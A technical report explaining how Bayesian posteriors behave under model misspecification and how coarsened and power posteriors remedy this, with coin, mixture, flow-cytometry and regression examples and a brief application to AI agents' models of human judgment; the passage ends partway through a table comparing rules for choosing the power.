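# Coarsened posteriors, bagged posteriors and cut models as remedies for misspecified Bayesian models

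## What Bayesian updating does when every available model is wrong

Bayesian inference starts with a list of candidate explanations and a probability for each, then uses the rules of probability to revise those probabilities as observations arrive. The revision only moves probability around within the list. If the true explanation is missing, the probabilities still sum to one, and more data still drives them towards near-certainty about something on the list.

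Statisticians have several remedies for misspecified models. Coarsening conditions on the model producing data close to the observed data, rather than identical to it. Bagging averages the posteriors from many resampled versions of the data. Cutting stops a suspect part of a model from influencing a trusted part. These methods come from ordinary statistics, but they are also relevant to AI, because an agent that learns partly from people needs a model of how people judge, and that model will be wrong.

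### Prior, likelihood, posterior

Take a coin that lands heads with unknown probability θ. The *prior* π(θ) is the distribution over θ before any toss. The *likelihood* p(x|θ) is the probability of the observed tosses x if θ is the true value. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product so that it sums to one:

$$\pi(\theta \mid x) = \frac{\pi(\theta)\,p(x \mid \theta)}{\int \pi(\theta')\,p(x \mid \theta')\,d\theta'}$$

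Bayesian updating produces the *posterior*, which this report calls the "standard posterior" when comparing it with a repaired version. With a flat prior and seven heads in ten tosses, 95% of the posterior probability for θ, the probability of heads, lies between about 0.39 and 0.89. A region that contains a stated share of the posterior probability is called a *credible set*. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the 95% credible set shrinks to roughly 0.67 to 0.73. If the tosses are independent and θ is fixed, this shrinkage is justified, because about 95% of such sets would contain the true value over many repeated experiments.

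Now shorten the list. Suppose the analyst allows only θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.7, with equal prior probability, while the actual coin is fair. Ten tosses with five heads favour 0.4 by about 2 to 1. A hundred tosses with fifty heads favour it by about 800 to 1. A thousand tosses with five hundred heads favour it by about 10²⁹ to 1. The share of heads was one half all along, and 0.4 is as wrong at the end as it was at the start. (Luck matters in the short run. About one run of 100 tosses in seven has 56 heads or more, and the posterior then leans towards 0.7 instead.)

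Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model *misspecified* when no value of its parameter gives the distribution that produced the data. By this definition, nearly every model anyone has used is misspecified. Nott, Drovandi and Frazier (2023), in *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models*, prefer a looser definition, under which a model is misspecified if the analyst is unwilling to act as if it were correct. They borrow the analogy of a slightly inaccurate clock, which counts as correct if the error doesn't affect its use.

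The strict definition of misspecification suits the mathematics, and the loose one helps an analyst judge when to worry. A model can pass the loose test at one sample size and fail it at another. Miller and Dunson (2015) point out in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening* that small datasets lack the power to reveal small departures from a model, so an analysis of a few hundred observations has some robustness without any special method, but an analysis of a very large dataset loses that protection.

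### Why the posterior concentrates anyway

What decides which wrong candidate wins is *relative entropy*, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

This is the average log-ratio of p to q when the data come from p, and it measures how badly q approximates p. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so the order of p and q matters (Shlens, 2014, *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory*). For the fair coin, D is 0.0204 if 0.4 is used in place of one half and 0.0872 if 0.7 is used (in natural logarithms). Each toss therefore adds the difference, 0.0668, on average to the log odds for 0.4 over 0.7. Multiplying by 100 tosses and exponentiating gives the earlier odds of about 800 to 1.

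Miller and Dunson give the general argument in a few lines. Write p_o for the distribution that actually produces the data and p_θ for the model's distribution at θ. For n independent observations the log-likelihood is a sum of n terms, and by the law of large numbers it is close to n times its average:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i) \;\approx\; n\int p_o \log p_\theta \;=\; n\int p_o \log p_o \;-\; n\,D(p_o \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

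The first term on the right is the same for every θ, so the rescaling in Bayes' rule removes it. What remains is

$$\pi(\theta \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\,\exp\{-n\,D(p_o \,\|\, p_\theta)\} \quad \text{(approximately)}$$

If two candidates differ in D by a tiny δ, the posterior odds in favour of the better one are about e^{nδ}, which becomes enormous when n is large enough. The odds depend only on the difference in D, not on its overall level, so if every candidate fitted worse by the same amount, the posterior would be exactly the same. A standard posterior therefore can't distinguish a best candidate that fits very well from one that fits terribly but slightly better than the others.

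The value of θ with the smallest D(p_o‖p_θ) is the *pseudo-true parameter*. The posterior normally concentrates around it, even if the fit there is poor. A strong prior only delays this. In the coin example, if the prior favours 0.7 by a million to one, the odds take about 207 tosses on average to become level, and the posterior then concentrates on 0.4. Jewson considers a misspecified likelihood more troublesome than a misspecified prior in models with finitely many parameters, because the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, while more data generally do not correct a wrong likelihood.

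Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that the posterior probability outside a shrinking neighbourhood of the candidate distribution closest to the true one goes to zero if the prior puts enough probability near that candidate and the set of candidates is not too complex. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show by examples that the usual prior condition for correct models, which requires some prior probability arbitrarily near the closest candidate in relative entropy, is not enough by itself when the model is misspecified.

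There are also exceptions. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) describes simulations in which the posterior settled on the best mixture of candidates rather than the best single candidate. The candidate set in these simulations was not convex, meaning that a mixture of two candidates need not itself be a candidate.

### Too narrow, or in the wrong place

A posterior from a wrong model can fail in two ways, and a cure for one may do nothing for the other.

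The first problem is that the posterior can have the wrong width. Let A be the average curvature of the log-likelihood per observation at the pseudo-true parameter, and B the variance of its slope there. In large samples, the posterior variance of a single parameter is about 1/(nA), while the best-fitting estimate varies across datasets with variance B/(nA²), called the sandwich variance. The two variances agree when the model is correct, because A then equals B, but misspecification can make B much larger than A. A nominal 95% credible set then covers the pseudo-true value with probability only P(|Z| < 1.96√(A/B)), where Z is standard normal.

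*Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2023) gives a clean example. The model is a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 1, while the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 25. With 100 observations, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.1, but the sample mean has a standard deviation of 0.5. A is 1 and B is 25, so the formula gives a coverage of about 30%. Huggins and Miller drew six datasets, and the credible set missed the true mean in five of them. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data* (2026) has a milder case, also with a wrongly assumed scale, in which the nominal 95% set has a coverage of 56% by the formula and 55% in simulation.

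For these normal data, the pseudo-true mean and the real mean are both 0, so the posterior is centred correctly and only needs to be wider.

The second fault is that the posterior can be centred on the wrong value. Suppose nine temperature readings in ten come from a good sensor, scattered with standard deviation 1 around a true value of 0 degrees, and one in ten comes from a faulty sensor that adds 10 degrees. The model is again a single normal distribution with variance 1. Its pseudo-true mean is the overall average, 1 degree. After 10,000 readings the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the true temperature lies 100 standard deviations from its centre. Widening the posterior to match the actual standard deviation of the average, about 0.03, still leaves the true temperature more than 30 standard deviations away.

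Jewson attributes this sensitivity to the logarithm. The penalty −log p_θ(x) grows without limit as the probability of an observed value approaches zero, so a few observations that are nearly impossible under the model can shift the best fit substantially.

A posterior can centre on the wrong value even without outliers. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* gives the example of a straight line fitted to data from a curve. The best slope depends on which part of the curve the data came from, so it reflects the sampling as much as the curve.

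Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, ask when anyone should base a decision on a pseudo-true value. In one of their cases, a model estimates the average effect of a treatment across a population by assuming that everyone responds equally. When responses vary, the best-fitting value can differ from the average effect, even with unlimited data. For a class of linear estimation problems, they find that a Bayesian who admits the model may be wrong still reaches the pseudo-true value only under priors that treat the error as negligible, and no longer reaches it after small changes to those priors.

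Their alternative is an interval centred on the pseudo-true value whose width grows with the model's overall misfit, a quantity that drops out of the standard posterior. The width can therefore compensate for a wrong centre, at least on average over the priors they consider. But the interval does not shrink to a point, however much data arrive.

Any remedy should therefore be judged by whether it gives the posterior a width that reflects the real uncertainty, and whether it moves the centre towards the quantity the analyst wanted to estimate.

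### Bootstrap, MCMC and modules

The *bootstrap* simulates new datasets from a single existing one. It draws n observations at random from the original n, putting each back after drawing it, so some appear several times and others (about 37% in a large dataset) not at all. It then recomputes the estimate and repeats the process many times. The spread of these estimates approximates the spread across new datasets. In Huggins and Miller's normal example, bootstrapped averages vary by about 0.5, as they should, because the procedure never uses the false variance of 1.

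*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) avoids computing the integral in the denominator of Bayes' rule, which is usually too hard to compute. In the basic version, a sampler takes a random walk through the possible parameter values. At each step it proposes a nearby value and compares prior times likelihood at the two points. If the product is higher at the new point, the sampler moves there. Otherwise it moves with probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the current one. The denominator cancels in that ratio. Over a long run, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the values it visits serve as draws from the posterior. Long runs take computing time, and a remedy that needs many posteriors multiplies that time.

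A *module* is a part of a larger model with its own data and parameters, often built by a separate group of specialists. *Better together?* (Jacob, Murray and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model relating air pollution to health. The pollution module estimates the pollution levels φ from monitoring station data Z. The health module has medical records Y and a parameter θ for the harm that pollution does, and it also depends on φ.

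Standard updating passes information between the modules in both directions, so the medical records also revise the estimated pollution levels, φ. This helps if both modules are right. If the health module is wrong (say it leaves out smoking), the posterior can reduce the total misfit by moving φ away from the values that the monitors support and towards values that fit the medical records better. Jacob and colleagues warn that this contamination is often unpredictable.

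### An agent with two models

An AI agent that works with people can have the same two-part structure. One part is a *world model*, the agent's beliefs about how its environment works and what state it is in. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, address the beliefs about how the environment works. They prove that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, with a bounded failure rate, must have learned the approximate probabilities that a given action in a given state leads to each next state. The proof covers finite, fully observed environments and holds for any agent architecture or training.

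The other part is a *model of human judgment*, an assumed rule linking what people want and believe to what they choose, rate or say. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that depends on such a model. It helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. It chooses its moves with the help of a neural network that predicts the person's actions. In one episode, the assistant builds the walls too tall. The person breaks a single block, and the assistant infers the right height and removes the other extra blocks.

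In that setting the hidden quantity is a goal, but what people do and say is also evidence about the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a Bayesian system, Scientist AI, that treats a human statement as an observation and its truth as a hidden variable to infer, since speakers can lie or be mistaken. How much a statement should shift a belief then depends on the system's assumptions about speakers.

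A delivery robot that sees pedestrians avoid a footbridge will treat their detours as strong evidence that the bridge is unsafe if its model assumes that people reliably take the shortest safe route. If the bridge is safe and they avoid it out of habit, each further pedestrian still adds to the log odds that it is unsafe, by the same arithmetic that took the fair coin to 10²⁹ to 1. Strain gauges on the bridge may indicate that it is safe, but the pedestrians can outweigh the gauge readings because there are many more of them.

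The robot could forecast the detours almost perfectly despite its mistake, so checking its predictions would not expose the error. Steinhardt notes more generally that a misspecified model can predict choices well while assigning wrong values to the hidden quantities behind them.

The robot's own behaviour can also keep the error in place, because if it never crosses the bridge, it doesn't collect the observations that would correct the error. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) models agents whose world models are misspecified, meaning that the smallest attainable relative entropy is above zero for some action. Such an agent's beliefs settle on the candidates closest to the data that its actions generate.

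In modular notation, Z is the gauge readings, φ is the state of the bridge, Y is the pedestrians' choices, and θ is what the pedestrians want. The question is whether coarsening, bagging or cutting can keep errors in the model of human judgment from distorting inference about φ, and how much of what pedestrians know about bridges would be lost as a result.

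## Coarsened posteriors: conditioning on data that are close, not equal

The standard posterior conditions on the event that the model produced exactly the observed data. If the model is wrong, that event never happened. Miller and Dunson propose conditioning on the weaker event that the model produced data close to the observed data, which may well have happened. They call the result a *coarsened posterior*.

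### Idealized data and observed data

The construction puts one extra layer between the parameter and the data.

1. A parameter θ comes from the prior. It stands for whatever the analyst wants to know, such as whether a coin is fair.
2. The model with that θ generates n *idealized* observations X₁, …, Xₙ, which nobody sees.
3. Something corrupts them slightly. Perhaps one batch ran under different conditions, or a technician mistyped some entries. The analyst sees the corrupted version x₁, …, xₙ.
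4. The analyst assumes only that the corruption was small, in the sense that some distance d between the two datasets is below a tolerance R.

The distance compares the datasets as distributions, so for coin tosses it depends on the share of heads and not on their order. Since the analyst rarely knows how large the corruption is, R gets a prior of its own. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\pi(\theta \mid d(X,x) < R) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\,P\big(d(X,x) < R \mid \theta\big)$$

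This is ordinary conditioning. The observed x are fixed numbers, the unseen X and R are random, and the formula averages over both. The factor that replaces the likelihood is the probability that the model with a given θ produces a dataset within tolerance of the observed one. Bayes' rule applies to learning that someone is "about 180 cm tall" just as it does to an exact measurement, though the approximate height is weaker evidence.

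Miller and Dunson derived two limits of the coarsened posterior. If the tolerance shrinks to zero while the number of observations stays fixed, the coarsened posterior converges to the standard one. If the tolerance stays fixed at r while the number of observations grows without limit, candidates further than r from the true data distribution get probability zero, and the rest keep their prior proportions. More data can't separate two candidates that both lie within the tolerance, because the corruption could account for the difference between them.

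If the mechanism of corruption is known and simple, Miller and Dunson would model it instead of coarsening. But adding a generic noise term usually achieves little. For example, adding normal noise to a mixture of normal distributions gives another mixture of normal distributions with larger variances, which is about as wrong as the original.

### From a tolerance to a power

Computing the new factor directly would mean simulating many datasets for every θ. When the distance is relative entropy, there is a shortcut. Let R have an exponential distribution with rate α, so that the average tolerance is 1/α and the probability that R exceeds a value r is e^{−αr}. Then

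$$P\big(d(X,x) < R \mid \theta\big) = E\big[e^{-\alpha\, d(X,x)} \mid \theta\big]$$

With many observations, the idealized data settle into the shape of p_θ and the observed data into the shape of p_o, so the distance approaches D(p_o‖p_θ). The coarsened posterior becomes

$$\pi(\theta)\,\exp\{-\alpha\,D(p_o \,\|\, p_\theta)\} \quad \text{(up to a constant)}$$

The standard posterior has the same form with n in place of α. Its exponent grows with every observation, and this one stops growing.

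As in the standard posterior, the part of D that doesn't depend on θ cancels. The analyst can estimate the rest, the average log-likelihood, from the data:

$$\exp\Big\{\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log p_\theta(x_i)\Big\} = \prod_{i=1}^n p_\theta(x_i)^{\alpha/n}$$

So the analyst raises the likelihood to the power α/n and never has to calculate a distance. The exponential distribution for R matters only for this cancellation, and Miller and Dunson's robustness results hold for many other distributions.

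The power α/n works only when n is much larger than α. With 100 observations and α = 1,250, the power would be 12.5, giving the data more weight than Bayes' rule does. The error comes from ignoring the randomness of the idealized data, which is substantial in a small sample.

For a coin, the correction goes as follows. By the central limit theorem, the idealized share of heads is roughly normal around θ, with variance θ(1−θ)/n. Relative entropy is roughly quadratic near its minimum, so e^{−αd} has the shape of a normal curve with variance θ(1−θ)/α. Averaging one normal curve over another adds the variances, which gives θ(1−θ)(1/n + 1/α). A sample of size 1/(1/n + 1/α) would have the same spread. The power that produces this effective sample size is

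$$\zeta_n = \frac{1}{1 + n/\alpha}, \qquad n\zeta_n = \frac{1}{1/n + 1/\alpha}$$

A *power posterior* raises the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. With α = 1,250, a sample of 100 observations counts as 93, a sample of 1,250 as 625, and a sample of 100,000 as 1,235. The effective sample size never exceeds α.

Some parts of this derivation are more secure than others. Miller and Dunson prove, under mild conditions, that the power posterior is a good approximation when n is much larger or much smaller than α. Between these extremes, they rely on the central limit argument, which applies to data with finitely many possible values. They call the extension to continuous data heuristic. The main support for this extension is that the formula agrees with the proved results at both extremes.

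In practice, the analyst multiplies the log-likelihood in an existing MCMC program by ζ_n. The sampler often moves more easily, because the flattened likelihood has shallower valleys between its peaks.

Coarsening works because it does not rescale the powered likelihood into a new, noisier model of the data. If the model is a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, raising its density to a power and rescaling it to integrate to one gives another normal distribution with a larger variance. The candidate distributions are the same as before, and the posterior would concentrate just as fast.

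Miller and Dunson point out that coarsened posteriors also can't be updated piece by piece in the usual way. With α = 1,250, coarsening 100,000 tosses together gives them the weight of 1,235 tosses. Coarsening each toss separately raises its likelihood to the power 0.9992, for a total weight of 99,920 tosses, which is almost no coarsening. A system that learns continuously would have to keep the running log-likelihood and, at each update, apply the power for the whole dataset so far.

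### A coin that is nearly fair

Miller and Dunson's simplest example is a test of whether a coin is fair. The null hypothesis, that the probability of heads θ is 1/2, has prior probability 1/2. Under the alternative, θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The experimenters suspect that laboratory errors could shift the share of heads by about 0.02. Near 1/2, relative entropy is about twice the squared shift, here 0.0008. Setting the average tolerance 1/α equal to this gives α = 1,250.

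For a share of heads x̄, the posterior probability of a fair coin is

$$P(\text{fair}) = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{N}\,B\big(1 + N\bar{x},\; 1 + N(1-\bar{x})\big)}$$

where B is the beta function. The standard posterior has N = n, and the power approximation to the coarsened posterior has N = nζ_n. Evaluating the formula for samples with exactly 51% or 56% heads gives these probabilities that the coin is fair:

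| Tosses | Effective size | 51% heads, standard | 51% heads, coarsened | 56% heads, standard | 56% heads, coarsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 556 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 1,111 | 0.92 | 0.96 | near 0 | 0.009 |
| 30,000 | 1,200 | 0.26 | 0.96 | near 0 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 1,235 | 0.0000005 | 0.96 | near 0 | 0.004 |

Suppose the coin is fair and laboratory errors produce the 51% heads. In small samples, both posteriors favour the null, partly because the alternative spreads its prior over many values of θ that predict the data badly. By 100,000 tosses, the standard posterior gives odds of about two million to one against the null, even though it is true, while the coarsened posterior probability of the null is 0.956 and hardly changes with more tosses. With 56% heads, a shift well beyond the tolerance, the coarsened posterior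 also rejects the null, though it needs more tosses than the standard posterior.

In this example the exact coarsened posterior is easy to compute. Miller and Dunson plotted it beside the power approximation, averaging over 1,000 simulated datasets, and the curves were indistinguishable.

The tolerance of 0.02 is not a sharp boundary. With unlimited tosses, the coarsened posterior is evenly split between a fair and a biased coin when the share of heads is about 0.537, and it favours a fair coin when the share is closer to one half.

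Suppose instead that the laboratory made no errors and the coin really does land heads 51% of the time. The data look the same, so the coarsened posterior still gives a fair coin a probability of 0.956, and no amount of further tossing will change that. The standard posterior would have given the right answer. The tosses alone can't show whether a fair coin was recorded with errors or a biased coin was recorded accurately, so the conclusion depends on how the analyst chooses α.

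### Counting groups

The obvious fix in the coin example is to treat 0.51 as close enough to one half. Coarsening is more useful when the wrong model distorts something harder to see, such as the number of groups in a population.

A *mixture model* describes data as coming from several groups, each with its own distribution. Miller and Dunson generated data from two equal-sized groups with skew-normal distributions, which are bell curves with one side stretched. They fitted mixtures of up to ten symmetric normal distributions to samples of 20 to 10,000 points. They set α to 100 because a plot of 100 points shows two groups but doesn't reveal that they aren't normal.

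As the sample grew, the standard posterior favoured more and more components, while the coarsened posterior settled on two. At 10,000 points, a typical draw from the standard posterior matched the overall shape of the data better, but it used several small components to build the lopsided shapes, so the two real groups were no longer visible. A typical coarsened draw fitted less well but showed two groups in roughly the right places.

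An extra normal component adds three parameters to a mixture (a weight, a mean and a variance). Bayesian model comparison penalises each by roughly ½ log n, or 1.5 log n in total. If the component lowers the relative entropy by, say, 0.005, it raises the log-likelihood by about 0.005n. At 100 points the gain is 0.5 and the penalty is 6.9, so the comparison favours leaving the component out. At 10,000 points the gain is 50 and the penalty is 13.8, so it favours including the component. With α = 100 the effective sample size stays below 100 however much data arrive, so the gain never reaches the penalty.

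The same thing happens in other models of adjustable complexity. Miller and Dunson simulated a time series in which each value depended on the previous four, and added a small sine wave that the model could not represent. With 10,000 observations, the standard posterior put its probability on far more than four lags, while the coarsened posterior favoured four.

Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, trace the problem to a mismatch of aims. Likelihood-based methods favor the model that predicts best, and a misspecified mixture can always predict slightly better with another component. A biologist counting cell types wants an explanation, even if it fits somewhat less well. Li and colleagues argue that a robust method should come with a formal guarantee that it recovers the true number of groups as data accumulate, provided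 that the analyst knows how far the groups depart from their assumed shapes and that models with fewer groups fit clearly worse. Miller and Dunson's theorems establish that, with unlimited data, a small change in the data distribution produces a small change in the coarsened posterior. They don't supply the guarantee Li and colleagues want, because a stable posterior can still give the wrong number of groups.

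### Sorting blood cells

*Flow cytometry* measures several properties of individual cells as they pass through a laser beam, often tens of thousands of cells per blood sample. Cells of one type form a cluster in the measurements, but the clusters have irregular shapes, and nobody knows in advance how many there are. Experts traditionally draw the cluster boundaries by hand.

Miller and Dunson took 12 such datasets from patients who had received blood or marrow transplants. They chose α = 200 by comparing the clusters with the experts' boundaries on six of the datasets, then tested it on the other six. They scored the results with the F-measure, which is based on the best match for each expert-drawn cluster and equals 1 when the two divisions are identical.

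The standard posterior scored between 0.45 and 0.62 on the test datasets, averaging 0.53. The coarsened posterior scored between 0.67 and 0.998, averaging 0.91, which is comparable to the best algorithms designed for this task. On one dataset of 23,377 cells, the expert marked three populations. Draws from the standard posterior typically had 13 clusters that each held more than 2% of the cells, while the coarsened posterior's clusters matched the expert's almost exactly. The power for this dataset was about 0.0085, so each cell counted as less than a hundredth of an observation.

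Miller and Dunson used the experts' labels on the first six datasets to help choose α, and an analyst without labels would have had less information for choosing it. The one poor coarsened score, 0.67, rose to 0.94 when they changed α to 500, so a single value did not suit every sample. They also used a modified sampler that only approximates the power posterior, because the usual method for mixtures, which assigns each point to a component at every step, doesn't carry over exactly to a powered likelihood. On smaller simulated problems, the modified sampler's results were close to those of a slower algorithm that does converge to the power posterior.

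Gorsky, Chan and Ma (2020), in *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses*, ran a test of coarsening that needed no expert labels. Ten laboratories had each processed blood from the same person, so every laboratory's data should contain the same cell types. With a power of 0.2, the analysis found 11 clusters in all ten datasets. Without coarsening, it found between 13 and 15, depending on the laboratory. Agreement between laboratories doesn't prove that 11 is the right number, but the differing counts found without coarsening can't all be right.

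In simulations where the model was correct, Gorsky and colleagues recovered the true clusters with or without coarsening. When they distorted the cluster shapes, the uncoarsened analysis split true clusters. However, they used a fixed default power of 0.2, which does not cap the effective sample size. A million cells would still count as 200,000, enough for small misfits to matter again. Miller and Dunson's power falls as n grows, which caps the effective sample size at α.

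### What the choice of distance leaves exposed

Because the effective sample size is capped, the uncertainty doesn't shrink to zero as the dataset grows. For the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the coarsened posterior can't become narrower than about σ/√α. Miller and Dunson regard this as appropriate, since an unknown corruption leaves doubt however large the dataset is. But if α is too small for the actual corruption, the credible sets are wider than they need to be and the model tends to look simpler than it is.

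The protection also covers only deviations that are small in the chosen distance. Coarsening with relative entropy protects against slight changes in the shape of a distribution, but not against outliers. In the earlier temperature example, one in ten readings came from a faulty sensor that added 10 degrees to a true value of 0. The relative entropy from the actual readings to the model centred on the true temperature is about 4.7, nearly 6,000 times the average tolerance in the coin example. Raising the average tolerance to that level would require α = 0.2, and the whole dataset would then count for less than one reading.

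A different distance, such as the first *Wasserstein distance*, can help. It measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. The normal distribution closest to the sensor readings is centred at 0.14 degrees under this distance, compared with 1 degree under relative entropy, so the faulty readings still affect the estimate, but much less.

The power shortcut does not apply to the Wasserstein distance, so the analyst has to compute the distance or simulate. The simulation method is *approximate Bayesian computation*, which was developed for models whose likelihood is too hard to calculate. It draws a parameter from the prior, simulates a dataset, and keeps the parameter if the simulated data are within some tolerance of the real data. The parameters it keeps follow a coarsened posterior. Users of approximate Bayesian computation regard the tolerance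 as an unwelcome approximation, whereas Miller and Dunson include it deliberately. With large samples and an exponential R, the coarsened posterior also becomes a *Gibbs posterior*, which multiplies the prior by e to the minus some loss, in this case α times the distance.

### A wider posterior in the same place

With relative entropy, raising the likelihood to a power changes how steeply it falls from its peak but not where the peak is. Jewson states the general rule that multiplying a loss by a constant changes the uncertainty but not the parameter value that best fits the data. Miller and Dunson likewise report that, for a model of given complexity, coarsened estimates have nearly the same bias as standard ones unless the prior is strong.

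For the sensor readings, the power posterior therefore stays centred near 1 degree. With α = 100, its standard deviation is about 0.1, so the true temperature lies 10 standard deviations from the centre. The 95% credible set includes the true temperature only if the 10,000 readings together carry the weight of fewer than four readings.

The earlier coin whose only candidates were 0.4 and 0.7 shows the same limit in terms of odds. With α = 50, the odds for 0.4 approach 28 to 1 instead of growing without bound. The confidence is much improved, but the answer is still 0.4. A delivery robot that coarsened the evidence from pedestrians' detours would also still favour "unsafe", by a bounded amount.

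Coarsening did change the answer in the fair-coin test and the mixtures, because the prior, or the built-in penalty for complexity, favoured the right answer and the cap on the effective sample size kept the data from overwhelming it. If the coin's prior is instead flat, with no lump of probability at exactly one half, the coarsened posterior for 100,000 tosses with 51% heads is centred on 0.51. Its standard deviation is 0.014, so one half remains plausible. The standard posterior has the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.0016, which puts one half more than six standard deviations away.

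Miller and Dunson show both effects in a simulated regression. The outcome was a slightly curved function of one variable, but the model assumed a straight line and included four irrelevant variables correlated with the first. The prior allowed any coefficient to be exactly zero. With 10,000 observations, the standard posterior fitted the curve through the irrelevant variables, and its 95% intervals for three of the six coefficients were far from the true values. All six coarsened intervals contained the true values, and the coarsened posterior put most of its probability on zero for the irrelevant variables' coefficients. However, its interval for the relevant variable's coefficient was much wider than necessary. Miller and Dunson also set α using the true curve, which a real analyst wouldn't know.

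Even when only width matters, a single power can't in general give every parameter the right variance, as Jewson notes. Suppose the standard posterior's variance is 25 times too small for one parameter and correct for another. A power of 1/25 corrects the first variance but makes the interval for the second parameter five times too wide.

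## How much to discount the data

Coarsening depends on α, the cap on the effective sample size, which the data do not determine. Choosing α amounts to judging how wrong the model is. In the fair-coin test, tolerating a shift of ε in the share of heads gives α = 1/(2ε²), so halving the tolerance quadruples the cap. If an endless run of tosses lands heads 51% of the time, the coarsened probability that the coin is fair is 0.96 with ε = 0.02, 0.95 with ε = 0.01, 0.67 with ε = 0.005 and about 1 in 40,000 with ε = 0.0025. The conclusion about the coin therefore depends on whether the laboratory's errors are closer to half a percentage point or a quarter of one.

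The usual Bayesian treatment of an unknown number, which is to put a prior on it and update, fails for the power ζ. The likelihood of any particular sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Raising it to the power one half gives 2⁻⁵⁰, and to the power zero gives 1. Smaller powers always give larger values, so updating ζ on the same tosses would always favour ignoring them. Rescaling the powered likelihood to sum to one would remove this bias, but it would also undo the coarsening. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, therefore rule out estimating the power (also called the learning rate) jointly with the model's parameters from the same data. The power has to be chosen using outside knowledge, other data, or a criterion other than the likelihood.

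### Plotting fit against complexity

Outside knowledge works well if somebody has measured the errors, for instance by having two technicians record the same tosses. For cases without such a measurement, the published version of Miller and Dunson's paper suggests a plot. For each of many values of α, the analyst computes the average log-likelihood under the coarsened posterior, which measures fit, and the average complexity, such as the number of clusters or, for the coin, the probability that it is biased. The points trace a curve as α rises, and the analyst picks the value of α at the corner, where fit has stopped improving quickly and complexity has not yet begun to climb.

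Miller and Dunson drew this curve for three sets of a million coin tosses each. When the coin landed heads 50% of the time, the best fit came at the lowest complexity with no coarsening. At 75%, the curve had no corner because only a biased coin fitted well, and the plot again suggested no coarsening. At 51%, the curve had a corner near α = 2,500, and values from about 1,200 to 4,000 lay close to it.

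The corner appears because 0.51 is close to one half relative to the range of the prior, which spreads a biased coin's θ evenly from 0 to 1. The plot can show that a simpler model fits nearly as well as a complicated one, but the analyst still has to decide whether the remaining misfit is error.

The corner was also broad in other examples, from 800 to 2,000 for a mixture of four groups and from 200 to 600 for a time series. Drawing the curve is also slow because, as Li and colleagues note, it can take dozens of MCMC runs.

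### Matching the spread of the estimates

Another approach ignores corruption and asks how much the estimate would vary across new datasets. In the earlier notation, A is the curvature of the log-likelihood and B the variance of its slope. The power posterior for a single parameter has variance 1/(nζA), and the best-fitting estimate has the sandwich variance B/(nA²). Setting the two equal gives

$$\zeta = \frac{A}{B}$$

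For the normal model that assumed a variance of 1 when the real variance was 25, this gives ζ = 0.04. A hundred observations then count as four, and the posterior standard deviation rises from 0.1 to the correct 0.5. The analyst can estimate the sandwich variance from a formula or by the bootstrap. For the same purpose, *Calibrating general posterior credible regions* (2015) adds a number that controls the posterior's spread and tunes it until the credible sets have the right coverage.

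Some theory supports discounting the data by default. *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* shows that, even when the probability of misspecification is vanishingly small, the likelihood power that brings the α-posterior closest in relative entropy to the true posterior is less than 1. But Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) point out in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* that such prescriptions depend on unknown population quantities.

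Variance matching, unlike coarsening, does not discount the coin tosses. A model that allows any θ between 0 and 1 fits independent tosses perfectly, whatever their share of heads, so A equals B and the rule gives ζ = 1, even if recording errors produced every head above 50%. For the sensor readings with one faulty reading in ten, the rule gives ζ = 0.1, and the posterior has the right width but is centered on the wrong temperature. Because the ratio A/B stays fixed as data accumulate, this posterior still shrinks to a point, unlike a coarsened one.

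### Choosing the power by prediction

Perhaps the most natural test of a discount is whether it improves predictions of held-out data. Grünwald's *SafeBayes*, which he and van Ommen studied in misspecified linear regression, applies this test sequentially. For each candidate power between 0 and 1, it forms the power posterior from the observations so far, then computes −log p_θ for the next observation, averaged over that posterior. It selects the power with the smallest total over all observations.

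Ray and colleagues compared SafeBayes with several other rules in a simulated regression. The fitted model always had the same two variables and noise with variance 1. In one version of the simulation, the outcome followed this model exactly. In the other, it also depended on a third variable, more strongly than on either of the first two. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times at most sample sizes from 100 to 5,000, and the selected powers behaved very differently as n grew:

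| Rule for choosing ζ | Correct model | Model missing a variable |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | Settles near a constant | Settles near a constant |
| Leave-one-out squared error | Settles near a constant | Settles near a constant |
| Leave-one-out log score | About half effectively infinite, the rest shrinking like n^−0.63 | Shrinks like 1/n |
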